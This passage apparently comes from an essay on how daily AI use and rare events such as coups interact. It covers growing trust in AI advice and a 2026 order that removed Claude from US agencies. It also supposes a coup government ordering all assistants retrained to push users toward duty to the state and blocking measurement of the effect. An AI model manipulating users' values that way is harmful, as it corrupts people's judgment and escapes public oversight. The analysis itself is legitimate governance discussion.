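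Surveys of values would also miss a coup's first effect, which is that most people's values stop influencing the government.

Analysts can also give rare events too much weight. If a regime might last a million years, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh any amount of ordinary drift in values, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. This argument supports precautions against coups that take little money or effort, but it is a poor reason to ignore effects that researchers can already measure.

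### How everyday use and rare events affect each other

Everyday use and coups could also affect each other. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill predicted that people would let AI make more and more decisions as they came to trust it, often without strong views about how it should decide. An officer who had seen a warning system give the right answer a thousand times might be less willing than Petrov was to question it. A president who had consulted the same assistant every morning for years might follow its advice on whether to obey a court.

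Daily use could also teach people when to doubt AI. Few Americans trust AI search summaries a lot, and someone who has often caught an assistant making mistakes may be harder to mislead in an emergency. But people's trust needs to match how reliable the system is in a crisis, and they learn little about that from years of good answers to everyday questions.

The effect of high-stakes decisions on everyday use is easier to see. After Trump's order in February 2026, the US personnel agency blocked Claude immediately, and Anthropic's models were no longer available at the Treasury by the end of the following week. The State Department and the health department also moved to drop Claude. That one order changed which AI many civil servants could use for ordinary work. Judge Lin later blocked the government-wide ban, but the leaders of a successful coup might ignore such a ruling.

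They could even order every AI company in the country to retrain its assistants. Anyone who asked whether to miss a cousin's wedding for a work trip might then hear about their duty to the state. Today, differences between companies and users probably cancel out some of AI's influence on values. A government that controlled all the assistants could make them push users' values in the same direction every day and stop anyone from measuring the result.
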